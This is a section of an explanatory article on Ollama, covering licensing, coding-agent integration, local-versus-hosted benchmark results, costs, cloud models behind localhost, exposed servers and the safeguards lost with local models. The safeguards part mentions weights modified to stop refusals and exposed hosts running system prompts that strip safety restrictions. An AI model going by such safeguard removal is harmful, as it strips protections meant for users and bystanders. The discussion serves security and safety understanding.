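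Critics object mainly to the clause's effect on forks, which are independent versions maintained by other developers. A fork must display the original project's name while also stating that it is unofficial. *Is it really FOSS?* concludes that this makes it hard for forks to survive. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's copy of the Nix package definition for Open WebUI marks the program as non-free. The developers point out that anyone can start from version 0.6.5, which remains under the BSD licence, but that option loses value with every release. A fork begun there today would lack nineteen months of improvements and security fixes, and its developers would have to write their own. Organisations that dislike the terms can more easily put a different interface in front of the same Ollama server.

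### Coding agents and `ollama launch`

A coding agent reads a project's files, edits them and runs commands, calling a model at every step. Claude Code and Codex come from companies that sell access to their own models, but both let the user change the server address. Before 2026, doing so meant setting environment variables or editing configuration files. Ollama (2026) introduced a single command for the job on 23 January, in version 0.15:

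```
ollama launch claude
```

The command prompts the user to choose a model, then configures the agent and starts it. The first release supported Claude Code, Codex, OpenCode and Droid. Claude Code connects through the layer for Anthropic's format, and Codex through `/v1`. Ollama's *Codex* page lists the equivalent settings for people who prefer to write them by hand. These settings define Ollama as a provider at the local `/v1` address and create a profile, Codex's term for a named set of settings, that pairs this provider with a model such as gpt-oss 120B.

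Because the profile is separate, the user's normal configuration stays intact. The current version of `ollama launch codex` also gives Codex a list of the installed models that can call tools, each with its own context window, and the user can switch between them during a session. In the Codex desktop app, however, the chosen model stays selected after the app is reopened, according to Ollama, until the user runs a command to restore the old settings.

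This convenience relies on other companies' software staying compatible. OpenAI's *Advanced Configuration* calls profiles experimental and warns that they may change or disappear. Ollama has already had to revise its instructions and now stores the profile in a separate file.

Launching an agent through Ollama doesn't guarantee that the work stays local. GLM-4.7-Flash, one of the models Ollama suggested at launch, takes about 23 GB of graphics memory with the 64,000-token context window that agents need. Ollama's menu also offers cloud models for people with less memory, but these models receive the code the agent sends. Even with a local model, Ollama runs Codex's web searches through its online service, which requires an account. A user who wants to keep search terms private has to turn web search off.

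NVIDIA's *CLI coding agent*, a guide for its DGX Spark desktop computer, uses the command to connect Claude Code, OpenCode and Codex to a local model. Ollama's list of supported programs now includes DeepSeek's coding agent, the Claude and ChatGPT desktop apps, and personal assistants such as OpenClaw. In 2023, developers of other projects wrote adapters to connect their software to Ollama. Ollama's developers now do much of that work themselves, for programs whose makers may have no interest in supporting Ollama.

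### Servers that imitate Ollama

So much software now uses Ollama's native API that other servers copy it. Lemonade, another program for running models locally, accepts requests written for Ollama's API, so applications built for Ollama work without modification. Some of those applications look for Ollama on its usual port, 11434, so Lemonade's *Ollama-Compatible API* suggests moving Lemonade to that port. Ollama then has to stop or use another port, because two programs can't normally share one.

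Lemonade's imitation of Ollama's API covers chat, single prompts, embeddings, and listing, downloading and deleting models. It leaves out `/api/create`, `/api/copy` and `/api/push`. A chat application would probably still work, but a tool that builds custom models would fail, and so would copying a model to a familiar name. These failures are easy to diagnose because Lemonade returns status 501 ("not implemented"), whereas Ollama's own imitation of OpenAI's API can drop an unsupported setting and report success.

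Projects that use Ollama's native API still depend on OpenAI's format. In Ollama's *Tool support* (2024), a native request describes each tool in the structure that OpenAI introduced, and the LangChain adapter converts earlier tool calls into OpenAI's form before sending them to Ollama. This dependence is much milder than relying on the company itself, because OpenAI can't switch off a local server or charge for its use. But OpenAI decides what the format contains, and when it began recommending the Responses API instead, Ollama had to build another layer to keep up with Codex.

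Programs that manage models are similarly dependent on Ollama, because OpenAI's format has no requests for downloading or creating models. The more of either company's format a program uses, the harder it is for its developer to switch. An application that only sends messages and displays replies can move between Ollama, Lemonade and a hosted API by changing a few settings. Open WebUI's model builder still needs Ollama because it relies on `/api/create`.

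## When can a local model replace a hosted one, and what happens to the safeguards?

Ollama's OpenAI-compatible API lets a developer point a program at `localhost` instead of OpenAI's server and keep the same code, but the compatibility is incomplete. Ollama can drop settings or cut long prompts without returning an error. The quality of the results depends on the model and the machine. Most of the protections are part of the hosted service, so they no longer apply when the program switches to a local model.

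### How good are the answers?

The best open-weight models are months behind the best closed ones, whose developers don't release the parameters. In May 2026 the research group Epoch AI put the average lag since January at four months. *How far behind are open models?* reports a lag of 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks but 8 to 10 on private ones, so public scores probably overstate open models' performance somewhat. The strongest open models are too large for most personal computers. In August 2025 Epoch AI estimated a lag of 6 to 12 months for models that fit on one top gaming graphics card. It warned that the lag in real use might be longer, because developers are more likely to tune small models for particular benchmarks.

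A lag in months doesn't tell a developer whether a given program will still work. Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026), in *AgentFloor*, compared 16 open-weight models, running in Ollama on a Mac, with GPT-5 on OpenAI's API. They wrote 30 tasks at six levels of difficulty. Above the easiest level, the model has to call simulated tools that search records, check constraints or submit a decision. A run passes only if both the final answer and the steps are right. Gemma 4 26B was the best open-weight model overall:

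| Level | Gemma 4 26B | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Following instructions without tools | 100% | 80% |
| One tool call | 100% | 98% |
| Two calls, the second using the first's result | 73% | 82% |
| Choosing the next step from a result | 53% | 51% |
| Combining several sources that may conflict | 40% | 42% |
| Long plans under lasting constraints | 0% | 10% |
| All tasks | 60.0% | 59.6% |

The near-tie overall slightly overstates how well Gemma did against GPT-5. All nine of GPT-5's failures at the easiest level came from one task, summarising an incident, where it used technical wording that a keyword checker didn't recognise. Karmakar and Chatterjee count these as real failures because much smaller models passed, but a human reader might have accepted some of the summaries. With all nine marked correct, GPT-5's total would be 63%. The samples for the three middle levels are too small to show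 which model is better. GPT-5 was clearly ahead on long plans, but its 10% pass rate is too low to be useful. It was the only hosted model in the main comparison, and it is no longer OpenAI's newest.

Model size was a poor guide to quality. Ministral 3 14B passed 19% of its runs, while the 8B model from the same family passed 55%. Mistral Small 3.2 24B passed 93% of runs with one tool call but only 16% with two in sequence. Karmakar and Chatterjee suspect a mismatch in the tool-call template, so the model may be capable of more.

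In *OpenJarvis*, Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues (2026) replaced Claude Opus 4.6 with Qwen3.5 9B in two personal assistants, OpenClaw and Hermes Agent, and changed nothing else. A compatible API makes this kind of swap easy. They tested the assistants on PinchBench, which has 23 tasks such as handling email and managing a calendar, and on 50 GAIA questions that require web searches and several steps of reasoning.

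| Setup | OpenClaw, PinchBench | OpenClaw, GAIA | Hermes, PinchBench | Hermes, GAIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 96.0% | 58.0% | 93.5% | 55.1% |
| Qwen3.5 9B, same software | 62.3% | 19.2% | 68.7% | 22.4% |
| Qwen3.5 9B, adjusted software | 88.4% | 41.5% | 87.9% | 40.8% |

For the last row, the researchers adjusted the prompts, tool descriptions and runtime settings to suit the smaller model. This recovered about three-quarters of the loss on PinchBench and over half on GAIA without changing the model, so much of the initial drop came from software designed around Claude. Rewriting only the prompts recovered about 5 percentage points, so a developer who plans to switch should also allow time to adjust the tool descriptions and runtime settings.

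A larger model helps too. Across eight benchmarks, Qwen3.5 122B averaged 80.3%, compared with 67.4% for Qwen3.5 9B and 83.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. However, the 122B model needs an expensive workstation, and the researchers ran it in vLLM, not Ollama.

A local model is a reasonable choice for short steps that a program can check, such as finding a record or pulling a date from an invoice, but it is much riskier for long research or planning. Karmakar and Chatterjee recommend using small models for routine calls and a hosted model for the hard ones. A shared API format makes this fairly simple, since the program can set the base URL and model name for each request.

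### Memory, speed and cost

The memory needed for a model's parameters, in bytes, is the number of parameters times the bits per parameter, divided by eight. Thirty billion parameters need 60 GB at 16 bits and 15 GB at 4 bits. The context window and the engine need more memory. Ollama's stated minimum for qwen3-coder, a 30-billion-parameter coding model, is 24 GB of graphics memory, with more needed for long contexts.

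Models in Ollama's library are usually quantized, as *Forensic Implications of Localized AI* (2026) points out. Saad-Falcon and colleagues ran Qwen3.5 9B at 16 bits, so a 4-bit version may not get the same scores.

They also measured speed on a request with about 32,000 tokens of input and 4,000 of output, which is realistic for an agent that has read a few files. Prices are from April 2026, and those for the Radeon and Arc cover only the graphics card:

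| Hardware | Model | Wait for first token | Tokens per second | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mac Mini M4, 24 GB | Qwen3.5 9B | 90 seconds | 9.5 | $999 |
| Radeon RX 9070 XT, 16 GB | Qwen3.5 9B | 1.9 seconds | 50.5 | $599 |
| Arc Pro B70, 32 GB | Gemma 4 26B | 1.8 seconds | 103 | $949 |
| Mac Studio M4 Max, 128 GB | Qwen3.5 122B | 6.2 seconds | 45.2 | $3,499 |

The whole answer takes almost nine minutes on the Mac Mini and under a minute and a half on the Radeon. An agent that makes ten such calls on the Mac Mini would need nearly an hour and a half unless it could reuse earlier work.

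Local models can be faster than hosted ones. In Karmakar and Chatterjee's test, Gemma 4 26B took 16 seconds per passed task, against 41 for GPT-5. *Foundation Models as Oracles for Refactoring Correctness Detection* (2026) compared gpt-oss 20B on a Mac Mini M4 Pro with GPT-5.4 at judging whether 226 code changes were correct. There, the hosted model was faster and more accurate, but a full run cost $0.79, against an estimated €0.31 to rent a similar Mac.

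Claims about savings depend heavily on what the researchers count. Saad-Falcon and colleagues report that local models reduce the marginal API cost about 800-fold, a figure that excludes hardware and electricity. In their tests, Claude Opus 4.6 cost an average of $0.009 per query. At that rate, the price of the Mac Studio would pay for about 389,000 queries, or more than ten years' worth at 100 a day. Someone who already owns a suitable computer can ignore the purchase price, and a heavy user who spends thousands of dollars a year on hosted models could recover it much sooner.

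Karmakar and Chatterjee include the cost of the machine, at $0.50 per hour of use, and find Gemma about 15 times cheaper than GPT-5 per passed task. A $3,499 computer would need about 7,000 hours of use to cover its price at that rate, and most personal computers are idle much of the time. On a rented graphics card at $2.50 per hour, Gemma is only about three times cheaper.

The savings are most convincing for large, steady workloads. *Large Databases Need Small, Open-Weight Language Models* (2026) reports a 390-fold cost reduction for queries that use a model to interpret database entries. In its tests, small open models did at least as well as closed models on text and images, but much worse on audio. The paper also cites reproducibility as an advantage of open weights, since a researcher can keep the exact model and repeat an experiment later. A downloaded model works without an internet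 connection.

### When `localhost` isn't local

Ollama introduced its cloud models in September 2025. They "behave like regular models", according to Ollama's *Cloud models* (2025), and also work through the OpenAI-compatible API. The following request goes to the usual local address:

```
POST http://localhost:11434/api/generate
{"model": "gpt-oss:120b-cloud", "prompt": "Summarise this contract: ..."}
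```

When a signed-in user requests a cloud model, the local server adds the credentials and passes the request to Ollama's cloud service, which runs the model. A local address in an application's settings therefore doesn't prove that the data stayed on the machine. The main sign of a cloud model is the word `cloud` at the end of its name, as datawookie's *Ollama Cloud* (2026) explains. However, users can copy the model under a name that doesn't include it.

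Suppose a law firm approves an application because it connects only to `localhost`. An employee with a low-powered laptop then selects a cloud model from the application's menu, and client documents start going to Ollama's servers even though nobody has changed the application or its base URL.

Ollama's *Privacy Policy* (2026) promises that the company doesn't see prompts to local models. For cloud models, it promises that the company processes prompts and answers only to fulfil the request, doesn't store them afterwards, and never trains on them. The company collects account details and some metadata, such as request counts. The policy also lists "model inference providers" among the third parties that help run the service, so prompts may reach another company's machines. Users can test a local model with the network disconnected, but they have to take the promises about cloud models on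 trust.

To turn off the cloud features, the user adds this setting to `~/.ollama/server.json` and restarts Ollama:

```
{"disable_ollama_cloud": true}
```

Setting the environment variable `OLLAMA_NO_CLOUD=1` has the same effect. According to Ollama, its log should then include "Ollama cloud disabled: true". The setting also turns off Ollama's web search, but it doesn't stop the application from sending data elsewhere, such as documents that LlamaIndex passes to OpenAI for embedding.

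### Which safeguards remain?

A hosted provider receives every request, so it can intervene in ways that the developer of a downloaded model can't:

| Safeguard | Hosted API | Local model |
|---|---|---|
| Training the model to refuse harmful requests | Yes | Yes, unless someone alters the model |
| Filtering requests and answers | The provider can do this | Only the application or its operator can |
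| Detecting misuse across many requests | The provider can do this | The model's developer sees no requests |
| Limiting or suspending a user | The provider can do this | The developer has no account to suspend |
| Withdrawing a faulty or dangerous model | The provider can stop serving it | Existing copies keep working |

The main protection that comes with a downloaded model is its own training, which can be undone. *OllamaDrama* (Elzer, Johansen and Vasilomanolakis, 2026) describes versions of open models whose weights someone has modified to prevent refusals. A user can also replace the system prompt, so an application's instructions offer little protection against the person who controls the machine.

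An ordinary developer is more likely to lose safeguards by accident. For example, a homework helper for children might rely on a hosted provider's content filter. If the developer changes the base URL to point to Ollama, the program runs as before, and no error shows that the filter is gone. The developer has to add a replacement, perhaps a second model that screens each message, and have enough memory to run it.

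Misuse detection also reduces privacy. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention* says that Google may log prompts to look for abuse. People who choose a local model to keep their prompts private deliberately give up this kind of monitoring. Ollama's cloud models fall in between, since they require an account and Ollama's policy lists preventing abuse among its uses of personal information, but the company can't later review prompts it hasn't kept.

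### Ollama servers open to the internet

Because Ollama doesn't require a key, anyone can use a server that its owner opens to the internet without adding a login. SentinelLABS, the research group of the security company SentinelOne, studied how common such servers are with Censys, another security company. *Silent Brothers*, their January 2026 study, reports that 293 days of internet scans recorded 7.23 million observations of 175,108 different Ollama hosts in 130 countries. China had just over 30% of the hosts, according to The Hacker News (2026).

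These hosts were not all open at once. About 36% were observed only once, while roughly 23,000 hosts (13%) accounted for nearly 76% of all observations. Home connections can also change address, so a count over a long period may include some machines more than once. Elzer and colleagues also cite nearly 20,000 exposed servers in Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices, and a cumulative 152,137 over 362 days in another study. The figures near 20,000 are probably the better guide to how many servers a stranger could reach on a given day.

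SentinelLABS also found that over 48% of hosts advertised tool calling, which means their models could request tools. It treats this as an ability to execute code and reach other systems. That overstates the finding, because the program calling Ollama runs the functions, and the scan didn't show whether anyone had connected tools. At least 201 hosts used standard system prompts that remove safety restrictions. The true number may be higher, because the researchers could see only the prompts that the API returned.

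The scans measured how many hosts were exposed, not whether anyone misused them. They also couldn't classify the network behind 16% to 19% of hosts, depending on the method. That matters for enforcement because a cloud company can shut down a customer's server, but there may be nobody to contact about a machine in someone's home.

Elzer and colleagues tested whether strangers contact such servers by putting four decoys online for 84 days, until 20 September 2026. The decoys, which imitated Ollama without running a model, received 290,887 requests from 2,793 addresses. Most came from automated programs looking for servers and listing their models, but some were attempts to attack the server or abuse the model. An owner who needs remote access can use Open WebUI's relay or another proxy that checks logins.

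### Does easy integration increase the risk?

Ollama makes it easier to use a model without supervision, because it lets an application written for OpenAI's API run on a local model, where no provider sees the requests. This could help both people who want to avoid a provider's rules and operators who never think about safeguards.

However, anyone can download the weights without Ollama and run them with other programs such as llama.cpp, so for a skilled person who wants an unsupervised model, Ollama mostly saves time. It matters more for people who would otherwise have given up on installing a model, but the scans and decoys don't show how many such people there are or what they do with the models.

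The developers who release the weights probably have more influence over the risk. In SentinelLABS's data, the Llama, Qwen2 and Gemma2 families were the top three by every measure, so a few companies' decisions determined much of what people were running. SentinelLABS doesn't consider open weights inherently a problem, and it credits them with enabling research that hosted services can't match.

Safety research is a good example. Inspect is an open-source framework for evaluating language models, created by the UK AI Security Institute. According to the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*, it covers coding, reasoning, agent tasks, knowledge and behaviour. A researcher writes a test file and names the model on the command line:

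```
inspect eval arc.py --model anthropic/claude-3-5-sonnet-latest
```

The UK AI Security Institute lists Ollama among the ways to use Inspect with local models, so researchers can give a downloaded model the same test as a hosted one. They can also keep that exact version for later tests and send it harmful test prompts without risking the loss of an account. The results apply to the compressed version they tested, without any filters a hosted service might add. If a model does unexpectedly badly, as Mistral Small did with two tool calls, researchers should check the template before attributing the result to the model.
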